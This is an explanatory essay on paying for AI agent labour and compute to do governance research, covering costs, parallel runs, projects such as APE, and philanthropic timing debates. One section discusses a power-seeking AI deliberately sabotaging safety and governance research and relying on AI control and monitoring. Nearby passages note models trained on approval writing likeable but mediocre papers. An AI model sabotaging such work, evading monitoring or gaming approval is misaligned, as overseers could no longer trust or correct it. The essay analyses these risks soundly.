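# Using AI labour and large compute budgets for research on society and governance

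## What it means to buy AI labour for governance research

Governance research is the study of what laws, institutions, companies and states should do, including the study of policies already in force. Paid researchers at universities, think tanks, government departments and foundations do nearly all of it. Some funders, researchers and AI companies now propose to buy part of this work as AI labour, which means paying for the computation that AI systems use to do it. The systems would read the literature, collect the data, estimate the effects and write the paper.

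Some governance research questions belong to policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's effect from data, such as whether a tax credit raised employment. Others concern a world with much stronger AI. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, asks how rival states could verify that each has slowed its AI development, what would stop a small group with obedient AI systems from seizing a government, and how one-person-one-vote would work once anyone can create new persons by copying software. Outsiders can use data to check an agent's estimate of a tax credit's effect, but nobody has data on elections with copied voters.

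### What the buyer pays for

A developer trains an AI model, which takes a great deal of compute (chips and the time they run). A research institute buys inference, which means running the trained model to get work out of it. The institute can rent chips and run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or it can buy API credits, which are prepaid access to a company's models at a charge per unit of text read and written. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which the institute's software sends text to the model and gets text back. Credits are the usual way to reach a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time.

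A model on its own answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a model with software around it that lets it use tools and carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and writes the next action, such as a web search or a few lines of statistical code. The software performs the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before acting again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one frontier model of late 2026, reports that in the company's tests the model worked for days on loosely specified engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

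### Three kinds of spending

Talk of "funding AI and governance" can refer to three quite different purchases.

A foundation can fund people, rather than AI, to study or respond to AI's effects. Humanity AI, a joint initiative of philanthropic funders, has announced more than $18 million in such grants. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, $8 million of that went to organisations working on issues such as democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education.

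A foundation can also give human researchers access to models. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the foundation already paid for ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for many of its grantees. Anthropic's fellowship for AI safety researchers goes further, though the fellows still run the projects. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and a compute allowance of about $15,000 a month, so over a four-month term the compute costs nearly as much as the stipend.

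Buying AI labour means having AI agents do the research. The clearest example is Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project of the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. According to *HLER* (2026), a paper proposing a rival design with more human involvement, APE identifies a research question, retrieves public data, writes the statistical code, produces tables and figures, and drafts the manuscript, mostly without direct human intervention. LLM judges, language models that grade or compare work, then assess the papers against human-written ones.

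People can keep a larger role when research uses AI labour. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) uses agents to test whether a published finding holds under other reasonable ways of analysing its data. Humans set the scope, review the configuration, enforce the checks between stages and decide what a fragile result means for the paper's claim, while the agents do the rest of the work.

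A budget line for API credits can cover either model access or AI labour. One way to tell which is to ask how output would change if the compute budget grew tenfold and the staff stayed the same. A pipeline like APE could write ten times as many papers, whatever their value, but a researcher with a better subscription would not.

### The price of one policy paper

Developers charge by the token, which OpenAI defines as a small unit of information that a model processes or generates. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists typical sizes of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

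An agent rereads the same record at every step, so the price of rereading matters as much as those two prices. The developer can cache, or store, text that the model has already read. Caching new text for five minutes raises the price of first reading it from $8 to $10 per million tokens, but rereading it from the cache then costs $0.20 per million.

The table prices one run that produces one policy paper. Every amount in the second column is an assumption; the prices are Anthropic's.

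| Item | Assumed amount | List price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text: 20 research papers, 200 web pages, and 500,000 tokens of data, program output and notes | 3.5 million tokens | $10 per million | $35 |
| Stored text read again: 300 steps at an average of 200,000 tokens | 60 million tokens | $0.20 per million | $12 |
| Text written: reasoning, code and drafts | 400,000 tokens | $40 per million | $16 |
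| Web searches | 100 | $10 per 1,000 | $1 |
| **One run** | | | **$64** |
| **1,000 runs** | | | **$64,000** |

If a human researcher costs an employer $150,000 a year and finishes four policy papers in that time, each paper costs $37,500, and a thousand papers take 250 researcher-years and cost $37.5 million. The assumed cost of a researcher is not high, since the Anthropic stipend works out at about $200,000 over a full year. The $64,000 that buys 1,000 agent runs would employ one such researcher for about five months, long enough for one or two papers.

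The $64 estimate depends heavily on the cache. Without it, the repeated reading would cost $480 instead of $12, and the whole run about $525. At OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-6 Astra, the same numbers of tokens would cost about $115 before search fees, mainly because OpenAI charges $1 per million for stored text. Anthropic halves its token prices for work that can wait, but not for the agent sessions it hosts. Prices also change over time, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than the model it replaced. Yet even if a run cost ten times the $64 estimate, it would still cost less than a fiftieth of the assumed human cost.

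Measured costs are similar. Gao and Xiao report that reassessing a published empirical study takes hours of agent time and tens of dollars. Their agents started with a finished article and its data, though, and an agent that has to find its own question and data may need many more steps.

The larger omission is the cost of researchers' time. Suppose a researcher on the same $150,000 a year spends one working day reading each paper and testing its main claim. At 230 working days a year, that day costs about $650, ten times as much as the run itself, and checking a thousand papers would take more than four researcher-years. If half the runs produce nothing usable, the compute cost per usable paper doubles to $128, which is still only about a fifth of the cost of checking it.

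A low price per run also makes it easy to buy more runs without getting better research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats cost as part of any claim about what such a system can do, because a system can outperform another by spending more, without using a better method. The survey cites work on web agents in which extra skill and memory modules rarely beat a plain agent with the same token budget once the researchers counted the model calls hidden inside the modules. A funder comparing two research pipelines would need to give them equal budgets, counted in the same way.

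### Parallel copies and dependent steps

A buyer of AI labour can start ten more copies of an agent at once, if its budget and the capacity on sale allow, whereas an institute staffed by people has to recruit ten more analysts. The copies can work in parallel on different countries, statutes or datasets.

This shortens only the work that the buyer can divide. Suppose that one agent would need T hours for a project, and that a share s of those hours consists of steps that each need the result of the step before. With N copies, the project takes

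T × (s + (1 − s) / N) hours.

Work that must happen in order limits how much time extra copies of an agent can save, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a project needs 100 hours of agent work and 20 of them must happen in order, ten copies finish in 28 hours. A thousand copies take a little over 20 hours, and adding more can't bring the time below 20.

In a pilot experiment, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data on one stock-market fund and asked each to test six hypotheses about market quality. The agents first worked alone, then revised their reports after written reviews from other AI systems, and revised again after seeing the five top-rated reports. The experiment cost $1,558, or about $10 per agent, and took about 25 hours. The human study they modelled it on involved 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. The 150 agents could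 work in parallel within each stage, but the stages had to run in order because the reviewers needed finished reports and the top five could be picked only after the reviews. Adding another 150 agents would have roughly doubled the cost without removing a stage.

Copies of one model also tend to repeat one another. The 150 agents disagreed over methods much as human analysts do, but they tried a narrower range of approaches and did not use some of the human teams' methods. So a thousand runs on one question are less informative than a thousand independent opinions. Gao and Xiao's later method instead gives agents different tasks. One agent lists the reasonable analytical choices for a study, another rules out the invalid ones, and others run and check the rest. This takes eight specialised sessions per paper, whereas the pilot used 450 agent runs on one dataset.

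Paying more can slightly reduce the time a chain of dependent steps takes. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for double the token price. It doesn't speed up steps that happen outside the computer, such as running a survey in the field, waiting for a ministry to answer a records request, or having a committee read a draft.

### Where the idea came from

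The proposal grew out of AI safety research. Cotra points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their public safety plans that they will give AI systems a growing role in safety work. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research calls on outside funders to invite projects that could usefully spend $100 million or more on compute or API credits, for instance on agents that search other models for dangerous behaviour. He acknowledges that such projects may end up optimising a proxy measure, a number that stands in for the quality one cares about but can stop tracking it when pursued directly. He would probably stop a programme in which that kept happening. Philanthropic grants in the field have already reached this size. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award to speed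 up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The award took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

Governance came into the discussion separately from automated safety research. Forethought's *Project Ideas*, from January 2024, listed policy questions that very fast technological growth would raise. In March 2025, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* brought the two topics together. It included automated safety research with forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and treaty verification as work to hand to AI systems early, and urged readers to win over the people who will decide where compute goes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* set out a longer agenda, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and argued that the world would have to settle such matters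 faster than its institutions are built to do.

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems automate AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In an interview with Rob Wiblin dated 20 October 2025, Cotra linked spending on AI labour to this period. She calls the window in which AI can greatly speed up research but is not yet beyond human control "crunch time", and she wants much of the AI labour available then to go to protective work: alignment, defence against cyberattacks and pandemics, and better collective decisions. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going to salaries, but she said most of it might go to API credits or rented chips within a few years.

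Academic economists came to AI labour separately, and their use of it does not depend on any view about an intelligence explosion. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the Zurich lab had launched APE by 12 February 2026, the date of Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). In April *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a comparison of AI-written and human economics papers, counted 912 papers from the project. Gao and Xiao's study followed in November.

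No comparable output exists for long-term strategy. In its career guide to the field, *Macrostrategy research*, 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people work full time on the field's AI questions. It expects AI tools for research and forecasting to help, but warns against counting on automating the work soon, because AI abilities develop so unevenly.

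## Whether to spend on it: the arguments for and against

A run that costs $64 is a waste of money if nobody needs the paper. So the case for buying AI labour rests on claims about timing, markets and politics as well as on price. Its fullest statement is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, in which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up AI applications that reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours adds a plan for funders. Combined and applied to governance research, their reasoning has six premises:

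1. AI progress will force governments and companies to make large, hard-to-reverse decisions faster than their institutions can handle.
2. Better forecasts, policy analysis and negotiation would improve those decisions.
3. AI systems can do a growing share of that work for a small fraction of what human researchers cost.
4. Commercial demand will supply some of the work late, or not at all.
5. Outside money and pressure can bring the work forward, and a gain of a few months could matter.
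6. People can check and use the results well enough for the benefits to exceed the harms.

A funder who expects slow AI progress can still think cheap evaluations of tax credits are worth funding, but has no reason to hurry and has much less reason to spend large sums.

### Fast change and slow institutions

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why we should expect hurried decisions. They estimate that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, the combined research effort has to grow far faster than it does now. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

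People and committees would not speed up to match AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the last century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They also cite the US drug regulator, whose advisers met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI labour could have prepared an analysis for the advisers within hours, but it would not have shortened the notice period.

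Forecasters disagree enormously about how much AI will speed up economic growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin described estimates of its peak effect from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra attributes the disagreement to two ways of reading history. One side points to 150 years of roughly 2% growth in the richest economies, during which electricity, television and computers arrived without any visible jump in growth. The other side points to the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2%, and sees no reason why it should stop rising. Each side can also readily explain why the other keeps getting it wrong, so years of argument have brought them little closer. A funder therefore has to decide without an agreed estimate of how urgent the work is.

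### What AI labour could contribute

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Forecasting, fact-checking, work on philosophical questions | Leaders see problems earlier and make fewer factual and moral mistakes |
| Coordination | Negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Rivals find agreements they both prefer and can trust each other to keep them |
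| Risk-targeted | Alignment research, information security, screening for dangerous pathogens | Defences are ready before the threats they address |

Governance research belongs mainly to the epistemic and coordination groups. Some of it would be too laborious for people. For instance, an AI system could work through a very large number of possible agreements between states and estimate how each possible coalition would react to each. An AI arms inspector might look at a state's secrets and report only whether the state was complying with a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI delegates that exchange confidential information, settle on a deal, and then forget everything except its terms.

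Most of these applications are tools, however, and the argument for a tool does not automatically apply to a research paper. Negotiators could use one piece of software hundreds of times, while a paper on how to verify a treaty may matter to twenty officials and go out of date within a year. The argument about compute carries over best. An institute that wants to move its human staff from trade policy to AI treaties needs years to retrain or replace them. With AI labour, it only has to give the agents different instructions and pay for the chips. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that, as AI systems take over research, whoever allocates the compute will increasingly decide which fields advance, so they advise winning those people over early.

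Besides compute, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend funding training data (such as working notes and examples of past mistakes), tests of how well a system does a task, and better software around existing models. They also recommend removing obstacles unrelated to AI, such as an awkward interface or an institution that is not ready to adopt the tool. They point out that a funder can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application tends to require broad agreement. In March 2025 they thought about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be making useful AI applications a focus.

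Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she supports the idea partly because people have repeatedly used new general-purpose technologies against the problems those technologies caused. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but police forces got cars too. Criminals used computers to break into systems, while defenders used them to automate the search for weaknesses and watch for intruders. She thinks people who imagine a new technology tend to picture its harms in more detail than the responses it will make possible.

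These precedents give limited support. Police forces had decades to adopt the car, and Cotra herself warns that AI might allow only a year or two. Police also got cars because taxpayers bought them, not because criminals created a market for them. Read that way, the history supports the view that somebody has to deliberately pay for the protective use of a technology.

### Whether the market will supply it anyway

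Forecasting and negotiation tools have paying customers. Ministers want to know which policies will be popular, investors pay for predictions, and a negotiation tool could earn back its cost in one corporate merger. If software companies will build these products anyway, a foundation would change very little by subsidising them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of this. They do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, and they think the gain might be only weeks or a few months for the most profitable or fashionable ones. They expect gains of many months to years where the commercial incentive is weak or few people have thought of the application. Their main reply is that even a short gain could mean a remedy arrives before the danger it addresses instead of after it.

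Whether that reply works depends on how much of the unprotected period between the danger and its remedy the extra funding would remove. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 20 and extra funding brings the remedy forward by four months. If the remedy was otherwise due in month 23, the funding removes the unprotected period entirely. If it was due in month 50, the period shortens from 30 months to 26.

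Nobody knows these dates in advance, but if the remedy is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, a gain of three months has a 3 in 48 chance, about 6%, of changing which comes first. That might be worth a great deal of money if the danger is catastrophic. The estimate also depends on the spending not changing when the danger arrives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the worry that work on useful applications could speed up AI in general, in which case some of the gain would be lost.

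The market objection is a good reason not to subsidise a general-purpose forecasting product. It is a much weaker argument against research on the terms of a treaty to slow AI development, or on the legal status of digital minds, because hardly anyone is trying to buy such research. Cotra makes the related point that companies will ordinarily use AI labour to make the goods, services and media people already pay for, and people have never paid much for moral philosophy or defence against pandemics.

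### What a surge of spending assumes

Cotra also describes a more ambitious plan, in which a foundation spends billions of dollars on AI labour during crunch time. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she set out the conditions for it to work.

The plan works only if there is a period when AI systems are good enough to transform protective research and people can still control them. That period has to last at least six months to a year without a dramatic slowdown in AI development. If an AI system went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, the plan would fail, and people would probably not notice in time.

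People also have to know that the window has opened. Cotra doubts that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, will persuade anyone, because models keep reaching the top score and researchers keep replacing the tests with harder ones. She would rather see AI companies report their best internal results every three months, along with the share of their code changes that AI systems both wrote and reviewed. The clearest signal would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come late. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep all this private, because a fast rate of discovery attracts imitators and a slow one disappoints investors.

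Finally, the AI systems have to be good at more than AI research. Cotra describes an unlucky sequence in which they become extremely good at making their successors learn more efficiently but remain poor at everything else until it is too late. She expects them to do worse the further a task is from programming and machine learning, and lists policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy among the tasks that may be affected. This is a more serious problem for governance research than for alignment research, which at least resembles the work the models do best. As a partial answer, she suggests that people could direct systems that excel at AI research to build systems that are better at the neglected tasks, though this would use up some of the window.

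Even if all three conditions held, Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because the companies redirected too little labour. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them (0.1%) on safety, though that could still be more than its human safety staff. According to Wiblin, no company had made a quantitative commitment about the share it would redirect when the interview took place in October 2025.

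Wiblin suggested a contract under which rival companies would each devote half their compute to safety, so that none fell behind. Cotra replied that such a deal would probably cause problems under competition law. A law could require the same thing, but regulators would have to define safety research and send technically expert auditors into the companies to check who was working on what. Cotra would prefer companies to steadily raise the share of compute they devote to safety as their models improve, since large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly.

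If the companies are likely to neglect protective work, outside funding for it matters more. But an outside funder would be trying to buy AI labour from those same companies just when they most wanted to keep the compute for themselves.

### Asking untrustworthy AI for the remedy

If AI systems might be working against people's interests, it seems foolish to ask them how to stay safe from AI. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that this problem is worst for alignment research, where the AI system would in effect be designing its own restraints, and milder for everything else. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a power-seeking system would have a motive to do bad work on anything that made people harder to overpower, including defences against bioweapons. It would also have a motive to sabotage efforts to help people reason better, because those people might then notice that it was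 untrustworthy. On that view, research on how to supervise AI companies is as exposed to sabotage as research on how to train a model.

Cotra's reply relies on AI control, which means methods for getting useful work out of a system without assuming that it is on your side, such as monitoring it closely. She is fairly optimistic that these methods will work on the first systems able to speed up research, provided those systems are not yet far beyond human intelligence. She acknowledges that checking everything slows the work down, while no longer checking gives the AI systems the power to take over. If the methods failed, so that AI systems helped only with making better AI, she would want the public to know, hoping that governments would then slow development down.

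Policy advice is harder to check than code. Developers can train a model to write working code because the code either runs or doesn't. Cotra observes that readers can also rate white papers, but that training on their approval produces a model that is good at writing white papers people like. It might take years to find out whether the plan in a white paper works. A buyer of governance research therefore has reason to worry about persuasive but mediocre work, even if its models have no aims of their own.

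### Slowing AI down instead

Many people who worry about AI would rather stop or slow its development than race to find remedies while it continues. Cotra thinks the two approaches are compatible. She hopes the world will slow down at the start of an intelligence explosion, because she thinks a year is too short to prepare for what follows. She would stretch the transition to ten or twenty years, preferably through slow progress, because restarting after a long halt could cause a sudden jump.

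She connects the two ideas through the share of the world's AI labour that goes into making AI more powerful. On the default path that share is close to 100%, and in a complete halt it is zero. Moving AI labour to protective work lowers the share, so it is itself a partial slowdown. It also gives people a way to use the time that a slowdown provides.

The reply is weaker in practice because it depends on companies moving a large share of their AI labour, and Cotra expects them not to. A company that moved only 0.1% would have a safety plan to show the public but would barely slow down. Cotra also thinks it may often be worth pushing AI capabilities a little further, to get systems that are better at tasks such as defence against pandemics while people can still control them. Supporters of a halt can fairly ask who would decide when to stop, since a company under pressure from competitors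 could make the same argument at every step.

This objection is easier to answer for governance research than for the rest of the plan. A government that wants to slow AI down needs to know how to verify that rival states are complying, what to offer them, and what to do if they cheat. A funder that favours a halt could spend its whole budget for AI labour on those questions.

### Leaving the questions to later AI

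A funder could also decide to do nothing for now. Research on the ownership of asteroids will have been pointless if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is hostile, and if it is trustworthy, it will answer such questions better than any researcher or model can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this reasoning is right for some subjects, and see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late.

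They then describe four situations in which waiting is a mistake. Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group that used moderately capable AI to seize a government would still be in charge when superintelligence arrived, and would decide what it worked on.

Some rules are hard to change once states have agreed on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. The norms countries are now setting on autonomous weapons could also affect how many drones they build later.

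Other measures take a long time. States need years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and officials need time to learn a subject. Terms of office also last for years, so the people in power when an intelligence explosion begins may still be there when it ends.

The last situation depends on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of ending up with everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources, because each additional share is worth less than the one before. If a share x is worth √x, a certain 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. Both countries can therefore gain from a binding promise to share, but only if they make it before either has won, because the winner would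 have no reason to sign.

These arguments establish that somebody should work on certain questions soon, but not that AI systems should do the work. Cotra advises people to concentrate now on whatever AI will be worst placed to do later, such as stockpiling protective equipment and holding the years of public discussion that lead people to consider a treaty. That advice favours spending on people and physical goods today. The best candidates for AI labour now are the narrower set of questions that negotiators need analysed within the next year or two and on which an early decision will bind later ones. Whether to hold most of the money for later is a separate question.

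### More papers or more advocates

Some people who accept the warnings about AI still see little use for more research on governing it, because they think the field already produces more good proposals than it can bring to the attention of people in power. Mass Driver (2025), in *We're not advertising enough (post 3 of 6 on AI governance)*, estimated that the field in the United States had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. This ratio is rough, since Mass Driver sorted people by their job titles and online biographies, and did not publish the list. Mass Driver's own advocacy group had also struggled to get funding from AI safety donors.

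The logic matters more than the exact ratio. Suppose the effect of research on policy equals Q × P, where Q is the quality of the available proposals and P is the strength of the advocacy behind them. AI labour raises Q, or at least the number of proposals, but does not change P. When P is close to zero, even doubling Q achieves almost nothing.

Segerie (2026), who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, expects AI to speed up research on safety and governance but not the slow human process of reaching agreement, so he thinks automation would make the shortage of advocates worse. He acknowledges that he has an interest in this argument because his organisation does advocacy. He still favours more research on open questions, such as whether AI systems can have experiences, and on how to turn political will into specific requirements for companies.

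Cotra agrees with part of this. She told 80,000 Hours that AI systems might work out what agreement would suit both the United States and China, but that people from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it.

AI labour is so cheap that cancelling a thousand runs would not pay for much lobbying. The objection still applies to researchers' time, because those who would spend years checking the papers could talk to legislators instead. Agents could help advocates by drafting briefings for particular committees or replies to public consultations. But if every interest group did the same, officials would receive many more competent submissions and might well give less attention to each. The objection is strongest against a pipeline that produces papers for no particular reader, and much weaker when an official has asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

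### Private money and public questions

Even if the research is excellent, it matters who chose the subject. An unelected foundation that buys the equivalent of thousands of policy analysts gains influence over decisions that belong to the public. A company that sells the models also gains influence, and an AI company has a direct interest in how governments regulate AI.

Critics outside effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the proposal's support, have complained for years about the power of large private funders. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation exercises power with the help of tax breaks, yet has no customers who can leave or voters who can remove its directors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's,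 and argues that it can influence which questions academics ask. Neither work is about AI labour, but both arguments apply to it.

Companies already have better access to officials. Segerie cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. Of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Cheap analysis could help civil society groups and academics catch up, but it could equally help companies prepare a better case for their own meetings.

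AI labour also removes a check that exists when people do the research. A foundation that wants a thousand analysts to argue for its preferred policy has to find a thousand willing people, and some of them will object, resign or talk to a journalist. AI agents mostly follow instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the same concern about governments, where a leader with loyal automated officials could rule with far fewer human supporters. They also warn that if only a small group has access to superintelligent advice, that group may become difficult to hold to account. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that some of the coordination tools they recommend could help small cliques gain and keep power.

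Foundations have paid for human think tanks for generations, so supporters can fairly answer that AI labour adds no new kind of influence. It does increase the amount, though, if a modest budget can now buy what once required a large institution. Supporters have a better answer if the funder publishes its questions, data, code and failed runs, because opponents can then repeat the analysis at the same low price and show where it goes wrong. Such openness works well for an evaluation of a tax credit but does little for confidential strategic advice to a minister or a chief executive, where private influence would be hardest to see.

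Reich thinks foundations can justify their privileges by paying for long-term, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, and by letting the public decide whether to adopt what works. A trial of AI labour with published results could meet that standard, but a permanent private policy service for governments would be harder to justify this way. Governments could also buy AI labour themselves and answer to voters for how they used it. Cotra would like them to prepare for this, but she notes that official rules make it harder for governments than for companies to adopt AI, and she fears that regulators will be left with much slower tools than the industry has.

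## When to spend: now or during faster AI progress

A funder that wants AI labour can buy it now, or invest the money and buy later, when the models may be better and the fund much larger. In the summer of 2026, people who agree about most of the dangers of AI disagreed sharply over which to do. The debate covered all charitable spending, but the case for waiting depends heavily on AI labour, because those who favour waiting expect AI labour to become one of the best things a foundation can buy.

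### The case for holding the money

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued for waiting to spend in their podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think donors who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously should expect their investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. They would spend most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than before it.

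MacAskill and Davidson also expect money to buy more during faster AI progress. Charities grow slowly today because they have to find and hire good people. Once AI systems can do those people's jobs, a foundation could expand a project about as fast as it could pay for the computation. MacAskill and Davidson would have AI systems research pandemic defence, information security and how AI models work inside. They would also have them work on neglected subjects that need only thought, such as social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They foresee a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for buyers who adapt faster than large institutions.

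They still want donors to give something now. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by Manifund, a grantmaking charity that saw a draft of the argument, the draft estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. For a donor with $10 billion, that is $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026 to the end of 2029. MacAskill thought today's good opportunities might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially favoured spending that would help donors give more, and more effectively, once the intelligence explosion began.

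MacAskill and Davidson discuss several risks of waiting. New donors may crowd out the old ones, overspending may attract grifters, and donors who save for a long time may lose interest in their original aims. A donor worried about losing interest could irrevocably hand the fund to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can presumably give away all their money without using up the best opportunities.

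### How much money is waiting

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, estimated in 2026 that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy at current valuations, most of it from Anthropic. He noted that another reasonable person estimated about $40 billion. The field's nonprofits use only about $1 billion a year. In his view, the remaining opportunities are already several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar.

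He calculates that giving the field $1 billion a year for eight years would cost only about $2 billion today if the unspent money were invested and doubled every year. Each later billion would then cost half as much today as the one before (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). He also estimates that donors have about 30 times as much money as AI safety organisations can spend.

Stein-Perlman sees two uses that might absorb almost any amount of money. One is buying inference for safety work during an intelligence explosion, though he is very uncertain about this. He writes that even if AI labour turns out to matter, funders may not be able to spend $10 billion or more on it effectively, in today's money. The other is buying control of distant galaxies after the explosion, if property rights survive, but he considers this a worse use of money than AI safety grants today.

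He also does not conclude that funders should wait. He advises them to spend more now if they expect that they, or donors with similar aims, will receive more money later. A foundation in that position can spend its present fund without leaving the later period short of money.

### Manifund and Mowshowitz reply

Manifund thinks a large donor should give away 30–50% of its budget by the end of 2029, rather than MacAskill's 5%. If every donor did this with Stein-Perlman's figure of $100 billion, they would spend $9 billion to $15 billion a year, compared with about $1.5 billion at 5%. AI safety nonprofits now use only $1 billion a year, so donors would need other outlets. Manifund suggests two, neither of which involves AI labour. One is American elections, on which it expected people to spend $20 billion in 2026 alone. The other is its own regranting programme, to which it suggests giving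 $100 million, so it has a financial interest in how soon donors spend.

Its main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding, but waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion. By then, other AI shareholders' holdings have also grown tenfold, and together they give $1 trillion a year instead of the $100 billion a year they might otherwise have given. The donor's share has fallen from 50% to about 1%.

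This example assumes that a donor's impact equals their share of total funding. That is reasonable if all donors are competing for the same few opportunities, but less so for AI labour, because $10 billion buys the same amount of computation whatever other donors spend, unless their spending raises the price. A better version of the argument is that richer donors will already have paid for the most useful research.

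The new money may also arrive more slowly than Manifund assumes. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion. In Asterisk's debate with Berger, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich noted that earlier generations of wealthy Americans gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year. Reich worries that donors will leave the money in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for giving the money to charities. Berger is less concerned because he believes these funds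 pay out around 20% a year on average.

Coefficient Giving has already sped up its spending in global health because it expects new donors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Monthly Roundup #45*, reports that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures are making a one-off increase in their annual spending on charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, from $175 million to $1 billion. He prefers this to holding the money, but warns that growth this large could distort recipients' incentives.

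Manifund also objects to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could eventually "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI system. It says that waiting for more powerful AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather expand the useful work AI can do today, while people still have some control.

In *AI #181* (August 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes further and tells anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible. He thinks money given later will do far less good, because either people will already have lost, or they will be winning, in which case funding will be abundant and the moments of greatest influence will have passed. He also objects to investing in AI companies to raise the money, because he thinks this would, if anything,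 speed up the danger. He accepts some hedging across possible futures.

Mowshowitz's argument leaves out crunch time, the period when the outcome is still open and AI labour can affect it. Money held for that period could be extremely useful if it lasts a year, but Mowshowitz is right if it lasts a week or nobody recognises it until it is over.

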